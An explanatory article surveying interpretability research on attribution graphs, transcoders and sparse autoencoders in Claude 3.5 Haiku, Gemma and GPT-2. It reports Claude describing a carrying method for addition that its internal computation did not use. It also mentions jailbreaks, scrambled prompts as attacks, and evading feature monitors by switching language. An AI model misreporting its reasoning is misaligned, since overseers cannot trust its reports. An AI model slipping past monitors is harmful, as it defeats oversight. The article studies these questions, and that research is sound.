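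For the Dallas prompt, the simplified graph contains a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, and then to features that promote saying "Austin". A second path runs from the word "capital" to features for saying the name of a capital, which also promote "Austin". According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model uses this two-step reasoning alongside "shortcut" reasoning.

### Swapping Texas for another state

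The graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers intervened in the original model. They changed the activations of a supernode, calculated how this would alter the MLP outputs over a range of layers, fixed those outputs at their new values, and let the model run on from there.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left the features for saying a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital but left "Texas" about the same. When the researchers suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model no longer named capitals.

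To test the middle step most directly, the researchers gave Claude the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph that ran through California to Sacramento. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt. Claude answered "Sacramento". The swap should not have produced California's capital if the Texas features were only a by-product of reading "Dallas". Swaps to other places also worked, but the features for some places that were not US states had to be activated more strongly.

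In May 2025 Anthropic released free tools for making such graphs, built by two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using a slightly reworded prompt for the output probabilities. This tested the result on another model, but it was not an independent replication because Ameisen and Lindsey were among the colleagues. The team multiplied the Texas features' activations by −4 and set the California features' activations to ten times their original values.

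| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | not in the top five | 30.3% |
| San | not in the top five | 11.2% |

The swap clearly changed the answer, but less cleanly than the one-word result for Claude suggests, because some of the probability went to "San", which begins the names of several Californian cities.

These tests provide uneven evidence. With attention frozen, the same linear calculation produces both the edge and the direct effect of one feature on the next, so suppressing "Dallas" will weaken "Texas" almost automatically. The real test is whether the later effects follow, especially the effect on the output, which Lindsey and colleagues regard as the most important evidence. Setting a feature to zero often does too little, so researchers push it to a negative multiple of its normal value, and they usually report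 the range of layers with the greatest effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect they need such large changes because their features capture only part of each mechanism. The swap is good evidence that a path through Texas exists and can determine the answer, but it does not measure how much of the ordinary answer comes from that path and how much from the shortcut.

### How much of the graph is error

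Influence on the output traces back to either prompt tokens or error terms, which have no incoming edges because nothing in the graph explains them. The replacement score is the share of influence that leads back to tokens through features alone. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from error terms, with more weight given to nodes that matter more for the output.

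Ameisen and colleagues reported scores for one example from the 18-layer model, a patent-office sentence ending in "telephone". The graph made with a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence led back to an error term. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was similar, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

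Longer paths help explain why two graphs with similar completeness can have such different replacement scores. If errors supplied a fifth of the input at every step, 64% of the influence would be free of errors after two steps, but only 41% after four. In another example, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

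But a shorter path may leave out steps that the model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Models often have to amplify information repeatedly to keep it readable as later layers add to the stream, and a single cross-layer feature can represent all of that amplification. The longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph could not show. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph is less faithful to it, even though it is easier to read.

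Among later papers, *CLT-Forge* reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and the small Llama model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four kinds of transcoder on 100 prompts and reports a replacement score of 0.617 and completeness of 0.902 for the best one. The replacement scores are modest gains at most, and they don't establish a trend because the studies used different models and settings.

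The replacement score has a misleading name, because it does not measure how well the replacement model works when it runs by itself. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes it as a measure of reconstruction and uses the model's actual predictions to measure replacement. One measure can improve while the other gets worse. In an August 2025 joint post by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues described training a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The gap in predictions shrank from 0.33 to 0.20 nats, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

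None of these scores shows whether the graph has the right mechanisms, so Ameisen and colleagues also compared its predictions with interventions. Across 20 prompts, they removed every feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. The graph's influence values and the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, which is fairly good, though the removals covered only a few layers at a time.

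A broader test compared how the local replacement model and the original model respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over more layers the changes diverged, especially in size. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction but did somewhat worse on this test. The graphs are most reliable for steps that are close together, and a long chain needs its own intervention tests.

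Error terms can also hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled-letter request for malware, which it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. Unusual prompts like this one are a natural way to attack a model, and the transcoder is least reliable on them because they differ most from its training text. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that they got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

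### One prompt at a time

An attribution graph describes a single run of the model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, a record of the steps a program took on one input. The Dallas graph shows how the model produced "Austin" from a prompt mentioning Dallas, but not how it stores facts about cities in general.

The original appeal of transcoders was that they might give general answers, because the weights between features do not depend on the prompt. For two features of a cross-layer transcoder, the direct weight along the residual stream is

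V_st = (Σ_ℓ d_s^ℓ) · e_t,

where the sum covers the layers between them. The difficulty is interference. Millions of features share the same stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games.

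Giving more weight to pairs that are often active together made the list much easier to interpret, but it also removes inhibitory connections, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time. Graphs for single prompts have a similar gap because they include only active features by default. If a model answers a question because something switched off its tendency to decline, the graph does not show that tendency. Researchers can look for inactive features by comparing two similar prompts, but they need some idea of what to compare.

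### What freezing attention leaves out

The graphs show what information attention heads move between tokens, but not why a head attends to one token instead of another. In the terms Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021, the graphs cover the OV circuits and omit the QK circuits.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the loss with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" features at the earlier mention led to "Sally" in the output. It does not show that a head attended to that mention because "Aunt" came before it, which is the defining behavior of an induction head. Researchers had explained that step in two-layer models four years earlier, so the newer method reveals less on this prompt.

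Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. When Haiku correctly chose answer B, 1945, for the end of the Second World War, the graph mostly traced the answer "B" to features active on text following "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers also found three features that seem to mark the correct answer. Interventions confirmed that these features matter, but the researchers could only guess how attention uses them. The Chinchilla study of 2023 had left the same question open.

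The Dallas graph has a smaller version of this gap. In Gemma, the Texas features that Hanna and colleagues suppressed were at the word "Dallas", but the model answers at a later token. Attention heads have to carry the information to that token, and the graph does not show why they attend to "Dallas". Ameisen and colleagues also froze attention in their intervention tests, so those tests could not detect a feature that works by redirecting attention.

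Attention scores are difficult to explain because each one depends on a query from one token and a key from another, so an explanation has to consider pairs of features. With a hundred features active at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of tokens, and several heads may contribute to the same effect. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic published an extension of circuit tracing to attention later in 2025. In 2026 Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and graphs, added a tool from the OpenMOSS research group that also traces attention.

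## What circuit tracing found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and how later work tested it

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs in ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, beginning with the Dallas question. Earlier studies had found models chaining two facts, so the Texas step was not very surprising. Some of the other graphs contradicted the team's expectations.

### Planning a rhyme

Claude produces one word at a time, and Anthropic's researchers guessed that it wrote the second line of a couplet by improvising until the last word, then picking one that rhymed and made sense. According to the company's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, they had set out to show that it did not plan ahead.

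Anthropic researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the graph for the word "rabbit" back to the line break between the two lines. At that token, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before Claude wrote any of the second line. If these features were a plan for the ending, changing them should change the line.

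When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a "green" feature from another poem, it wrote one that ended in "green". The switch to "green" worked only when they made it at the line-break token. The planned word also influenced the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording to suit "habit".

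Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, though one of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder failed to capture these features in the other poems or Claude does not always plan. The experiments are good evidence that Claude can plan a rhyme and write towards it, but injecting a plan does not show how often Claude forms one on its own.

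### Adding 36 and 59

Claude answers 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. To learn what the features respond to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The graph for the answer, 95, has two parallel paths. On one, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

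The last-digit feature was also active on text that contains no plus sign. In citations of the journal *Polymer*, for instance, it helped predict the year of volume 36. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus the volume number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

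When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Claude had answered in one word, so it had not written out any steps that this could describe. The graph for this longer exchange contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, and learns to do arithmetic separately. A model's account of its own method can therefore be wrong even when its answer is right and it has no apparent reason to mislead.

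### The opposite of "small" in three languages

The researchers also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while other features represented the language and led to the right word in that language. This suggested that Claude works out the answer using concepts shared between languages and converts it into a particular language at the end.

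They tested this by exchanging one part at a time. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features, also from an English prompt, it gave an opposite of "hot" in that language. Exchanging the language features changed the language of the answer and left the rest of the computation intact. The synonym features had to be activated more strongly than is natural. The answer switched at about four times their normal activation, and the experiment used six times.

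The circuits overlapped only partly. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The features for largeness also promoted English words more directly than French or Chinese words.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this sharing more broadly, using paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of features active on both texts by the number active on either. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and much higher in the middle. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. This result describes the model's general behaviour, but it covers only which features are active, not how they interact.

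### Unfamiliar names

Claude completes the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Nothing suggests that this is true, but a sport is a likely continuation. When a user asks in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologises and says it has no record of such a person. Companies train their chatbots to respond this way, and the researchers wanted to know what the training had changed.

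In the graph, a group of "can't answer" features received input directly from features that are active in any chat, so declining seemed to be the default. The researchers guessed that features for familiar people and known answers switch this default off. In the graph for the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known answers were active and inhibited the "can't answer" features, which was consistent with the guess.

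Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Claude name a sport, such as chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical". The account predicts that activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question should make Claude decline, but it did not. Most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, which Lindsey and colleagues took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

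The account also explained an error that the researchers had not induced. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and inhibiting them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. When the researchers asked about Josh Batson, a member of their team, those features stayed inactive and Claude said it did not know.

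### What the selected prompts can establish

Lindsey and colleagues published only successes, drawn from the roughly one in four prompts on which the graphs gave them satisfying insight. They describe the examples as existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and say that each account covers only a small fraction of what the model does on that prompt. They tried to run the interventions only after choosing the cases, which makes it less likely that they picked cases because the interventions had worked. This doesn't reduce the larger bias towards prompts with readable graphs. If models solve easy problems in clean steps and hard ones through many small, overlapping influences, this method would mostly find the clean steps.

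The evidence therefore supports broader claims about some findings than others. The overlap between languages and the injected rhymes were tested on varied samples of text. The evidence for the two complementary paths for addition and the default refusal comes mainly from a handful of prompts, and interventions confirmed most but not all of the proposed mechanisms. None of the studies measured how much of Claude's everyday behaviour any of these circuits explains.

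When a graph works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting validation. Tracing circuits by hand took months. But each graph explains the choice of only one token, so at two hours each, graphing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 2,000 hours, about a working year. Most tokens would not need a graph, but someone would have to work out which ones do. Lindsey and colleagues also warned against relying on the method for safety audits, because it would quite likely miss the computation that mattered.

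### Replications on open models

Outside researchers could not repeat these experiments on Haiku because they had neither its weights nor its transcoder. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free tools that work on small open models. They include an interface on Neuronpedia, built by the research group Decode, where people can make and explore graphs without their own hardware. By August 2025, users had generated over 7,000 graphs there. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a separate library, and Goodfire wrote its own version.

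Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported in a joint post with researchers from these groups and Google DeepMind that the replications reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma 2, for example, connected Dallas to Austin both directly and through Texas. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters had features that mark where a clause ends. Hanna and Mueller found that it uses them on fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may or may not belong to the first clause. Changing these features changed how the model continued the fragments.

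Other graphs were harder to interpret. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seemed to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". The researchers could not tell whether the models really use these loosely related features or whether the transcoder had split one rhyme feature into several that fit poorly.

Goodfire chose a behaviour that other researchers had already explained by hand. GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some features in the graph made sense, such as one that is active when the first year ends in a number close to 11 and promotes larger numbers. Another feature promotes even numbers after an odd year, which doesn't help with this task. The graph's explanation differed somewhat from the earlier one, largely because many features were active only on a narrow range of years. Goodfire suggested that comparing graphs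 for prompts with many different years might reveal the general circuit.

These replications show that the method works for other researchers and on other models, but they provide little evidence about whether it works on larger ones. The models were much weaker than Haiku, and the joint post called the mechanisms found in them less "exciting".

### Why a head attends where it does

The French graph for the opposite of "small" was missing the most important step. The "opposite" features seemed to work by changing where attention heads attend, but attribution graphs treat attention as fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) filled this gap.

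When a head attends from one token, with residual stream x, to a second token, with stream y, the score (the dot product of query and key) is xᵀW_QᵀW_K y. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each stream as a sum of features, x ≈ Σ a_i d_i and y ≈ Σ b_j d_j, so the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score ≈ Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (d_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_j)

The researchers also include terms for biases and for reconstruction error, then list the largest terms. A large term means that a feature at the first token and a feature at the second together made the head attend. For each edge in a graph, they also calculate how much each head contributed. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so they use sparse autoencoders on every layer of the residual stream instead of transcoders. This limits each edge to a single layer of heads, but effects through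 MLP layers are no longer linear.

For the French prompt, the important heads responded to "opposite" features at the token where the model answers. Inhibiting these features made Claude predict synonyms such as "faible" (weak) instead of "grand". For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the heads matched features for names of aunts and uncles. Removing these features from the keys at "Sally" made Claude predict generic aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally". The researchers had to change 3–10% of all heads to do this, apparently because other heads compensate when some stop attending, as the backup name mover heads did in GPT-2 small.

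The method also explained much of how Claude answers multiple-choice questions, which had been unclear since the 2023 Chinchilla study. Some attention heads tend to attend to options with "correct answer" features, more strongly when the context calls for a choice. When the researchers moved these features from the right option to a wrong one, Claude's answer changed to the wrong option. But when they tried to trace how Claude had identified 1945 as the end of World War II, error terms hid the inputs from earlier tokens.

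Kamath and colleagues found an unexpected mechanism for answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a banana is yellow. One set of attention heads attends when a property fits the object, and another attends when it does not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change Claude's answer from "Yes" to "No". There was no clear evidence that Claude first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the one in the question. The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 is 23, again with no clear sign that Claude calculated the sum first.

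Kamath and colleagues considered the addition a qualitative improvement, because the original graphs had been useless for many prompts whose main step happens in attention. Others had already split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, but mainly for heads that researchers had identified by hand. The new method can start from any edge in a graph. It explains attention scores more completely than it explains where a head attends, because tokens compete for the head's attention and it may attend to one token because another scored low.

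### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

Attribution graphs also depend on the assumption that a transcoder which gives the same outputs as an MLP layer computes them in the same way. The transcoder replaces the layer's computation, and it could produce the same outputs through a different one. Sparse autoencoders don't carry this risk because they only describe activations, though a poor one may be unhelpful.

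In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (August 2025), Olah built a case where the transcoder uses a different mechanism from the network it replaces. The original network outputs the absolute value of each number in a list, and handles every number separately. A transcoder trained on random lists learned to do the same. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder now developed a feature that recognises this whole list and outputs it in one step, which the original network doesn't do. Training with a sparsity penalty favours this feature because the penalty is lower for one active feature than for three.

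In a simplified version, suppose the memorising feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to the first three outputs. On the repeated list it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the original network gives 1.1, 1, 1, but the feature gives 1.1, 1.1, 1.1. A graph for the repeated list would therefore show each of these outputs depending on all three inputs, although each depends on only one in the original network.

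The example also suggests penalising the transcoder when small changes in the input affect its outputs differently from the layer's. The penalty removed the memorising feature in the toy problem, though it left some other features slightly distorted. Olah presented the work as preliminary and did not test how common the problem is in real models. Training text contains a lot of repetition, so the conditions for the problem do exist.

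Cross-layer transcoders can also reproduce a model's outputs without reproducing the steps that led to them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, demonstrates this in another toy model. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it checks whether both a ≠ b and c ≠ d. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output exactly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and produced the final answer directly, like a lookup table. A transcoder trained separately for each layer recovered the two actual steps.

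This happens because the sparsity penalty depends on the joint length of all the directions a feature writes. If a feature writes to four layers with directions of equal length, their joint length is √4 = 2 times that of one direction, while four separate features would incur four times the penalty of one. Skipping a step therefore often incurs a smaller penalty than representing it.

The evidence from real models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2, the two kinds led to conflicting conclusions about how the model completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The separate transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs working with features specific to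 the licence, whereas the cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation. The verb features activated on 11 of 20 prompts with unrelated lists and on none of the controls, and steering them changed "sell" to "selling". The features are evidently real, but nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer version could be right about this passage.

This bias affects how to read the original Haiku graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues made with cross-layer transcoders. It makes the Texas step more credible, since the method tends to leave such steps out. It also makes a direct path from Dallas to Austin weaker evidence of a real shortcut, although Gemma's graphs, made with separate transcoders, contain a direct path too. Most importantly, the absence of an intermediate step from a graph is poor evidence that the model skipped it, which makes it harder to tell whether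 a model reasoned or merely remembered.

An obvious alternative is to use a separate transcoder for each layer, though Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had found that these get somewhat lower replacement scores. The 2026 paper's preferred fix is to penalize each layer's direction separately. One reader who had tried something similar on a Qwen 3 model reported little difference in how active features were distributed across layers.

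### Counting characters along a curve

A transcoder can also be faithful and still make a mechanism look more complicated than it is. The joint post cited evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, somewhat like the small network that learned remainders. Attribution graphs of addition instead show dozens of lookup-table features, each covering a small patch of the helix, and nothing in the graph connects the patches.

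In October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues worked out such a case in detail in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Many documents have lines of limited width, and Claude 3.5 Haiku can predict where the line breaks fall. It receives only tokens, so it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. In one example, the limit is about 50 characters and the line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, which would bring the line to 52.

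The attribution graph showed features for the current position, the previous line's width and the space remaining. The researchers then looked for similar features on ordinary prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Ten features covered the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55. When they averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and the ten features were points along it. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance in the averages.

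A linear probe predicts the count very well, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). Anyone who stopped there would conclude that the model stores the count along a straight line. But a straight line would be of little use for finding the end of a line of text. A head compares two quantities by multiplying them, and the product of a count and a width just grows as either grows. On a curve, the head can rotate one quantity against the other. In a simplified version with a circle, count c lies at angle wc and width k at angle wk. If the head rotates the count forward by wd, its score is

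cos(w(k − c − d)),

which peaks when exactly d characters remain.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that compare the number of characters so far in a line with the line's width. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and the matching width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head's query and key matrices transform them, the directions for counts slightly below the width line up with it almost perfectly. A single head can give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so several heads rotate the directions by different amounts. Near the end of the model, the directions for the space remaining and the length of the next word are at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

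Interventions supported this account. Removing the six-dimensional part of the activations that holds the count seriously harmed Claude's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count in the "aluminum" example with a different one changed whether Claude broke the line. The researchers also noticed that some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark a new position in records of code changes, and predicted that inserting them into ordinary text would disrupt the count. It did. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect, and the few that were seriously disruptive were mostly related to code too.

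Of the Haiku studies, the one on line breaking gives the most complete account of a mechanism, and the researchers tested it on many texts and line widths instead of a few prompts. They did not work out how Claude combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words that span several tokens. The task was also unusually convenient to study because the researchers knew to look for a character count.

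The study supports the use of feature dictionaries but also shows their limits. The researchers made little progress when they first tried probes and patching alone, because they were looking for the wrong quantities in the wrong places. They learned where to look from the features. But features alone would have left them with a long list of interactions, which they call a "complexity tax", and finding the curve took a lot of manual work that no existing method automates.

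Later studies suggest that such curves are not universal. Bassi and Tomar's *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) examines four other ordered quantities in Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 models, including indentation and the depth of nested brackets. It finds similar curves when a model can work out the quantity from the tokens themselves. When the model has to combine information from several positions or extract it from meaning, the representations have more dimensions or no coherent shape. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* finds that size alone does not determine how well open models handle line breaks. It also reports that automatic labels for features often miss their role in counting, which is a problem for attempts to speed up this work by having a language model do the labelling.

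### Images, and the remaining manual work

By 2026, researchers were also tracing models that process or generate images. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to image generators. On one high-end chip, a graph took an average of 46 minutes for FLUX.1 [dev] and 23 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The researchers removed features one at a time and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. The median rank correlation was 0.64 for FLUX.1 [dev], 0.57 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and 0.69 for a faster version of FLUX.1. Ameisen and colleagues had reported 0.72 for their small language model, using a somewhat different test. The method evidently carries over to a very different kind of network, but there is no sign yet that its graphs are becoming more faithful.

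Generating the graphs now takes fairly little compute, but people still have to interpret them. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that take both pictures and text, and it also relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph.

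## 2025: negative results for sparse autoencoders and the turn to practical aims

By the end of 2024, researchers had shown that sparse autoencoders work on very large models, but had mostly judged them by reconstruction error, sparsity and how sensible the features looked. A sparse autoencoder can do well on all three measures and still be useless for any practical task, or contain features that the model does not use. In 2025 several groups tested for both problems, with mostly disappointing results.

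The results support the conclusion that SAEs are poor tools for detecting or steering concepts that researchers can already name. They also support the conclusion that SAEs do not find the model's real units, if it has any. Either conclusion could be true without the other. For example, a dictionary of the model's real units might not help detect harmful requests if the model has no unit for harmful intent.

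### Harmful requests in disguise

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAE features could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They expected features to have an advantage on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can use every entry in the residual stream, so it may learn accidental properties of its training examples. A probe limited to a few features, each for a recognisable concept, should be less prone to this.

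The researchers used the 9-billion-parameter chatbot version of Gemma 2. The training set combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless instructions from another. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, texts designed to make a chatbot ignore its rules, for instance by asking it to play a character. They also created harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The 3,850 examples of unfamiliar data came from other collections and used new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

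The researchers measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Probes that combined about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar data, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the dictionary further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

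Some of the relevant information was missing from the dictionary. A linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions had an AUC only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when tested on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data.

The dictionary did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the results somewhat understate the dictionary's value.

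Smith and colleagues could not tell why the features did badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not have helped. Or the dictionary may have missed or blurred the concepts that matter. The team would not have changed course because of this result alone, but other groups had found similar problems, so they decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They also doubted that related methods such as transcoders would soon transform the field. Anthropic published its attribution graphs the same month.

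### 113 probing tasks

Because a single task might happen to suit SAEs badly, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each dataset, they trained probes on the SAE features (usually 16 or 128) whose average activations differed most between the two answers. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the original activations, including linear probes and small neural networks.

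Reporting only the best of many SAE probes would have been unfair, because some would win by luck. The researchers imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to new examples. They compared the practitioner's results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

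The researchers had expected SAE features to be more useful under difficult conditions, so they also tested very small training sets (as few as two examples), unbalanced classes, and training sets with up to half the labels randomly changed. In the test with changed labels, they compared one SAE probe directly with a linear probe because validation data would also have been unreliable. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these settings.

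They also tested eight tasks on examples that differed systematically from the training data, and here too the SAE probes often did worse. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a feature for living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. The feature was not active on the French phrase, so it represented something narrower than its label suggested. This is a serious problem for using features as monitors, because a user could avoid detection by changing language.

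An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on the last token 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when both used only the last token. But the figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that they had really wanted SAEs to win, but that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until they found a stronger alternative.

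The study is strong evidence about probing but only indirect evidence about whether dictionaries contain a model's true features. The researchers acknowledged that even the true features might offer only a small advantage over ordinary probes.

### Steering towards a named concept

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering as well as detection. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and two in the 9-billion-parameter version. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, half of them containing it. The detection task was to recognise the concept in new passages, and the steering task was to make Gemma include it in its answer to an unrelated instruction.

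Another language model gave each steered answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. If these scores are c, i and f, the overall score is their harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept gets zero. The table shows average results for some of the methods.

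| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked far better than adding an SAE feature. Linear probes were even worse for steering, although they were among the best at detection, so a direction that detects a concept may work poorly for producing it.

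Bad labels explain most of the gap in detection. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of the SAE features themselves, which should have favoured SAEs, but many descriptions were shallow or wrong. When the researchers used the training examples to pick the best feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That was only slightly better than a classifier that just counted words, which scored 0.914. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

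Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a different method to choose SAE features. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept only those that also scored well on a measure of their effect on the output. These features steered Gemma almost as well as LoRA does in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. The comparison favours SAEs because the researchers kept the 50 best matches between features and tags instead of testing concepts chosen in advance. Their method also needs labelled data, although one of the main attractions of SAEs was that they didn't need labels.

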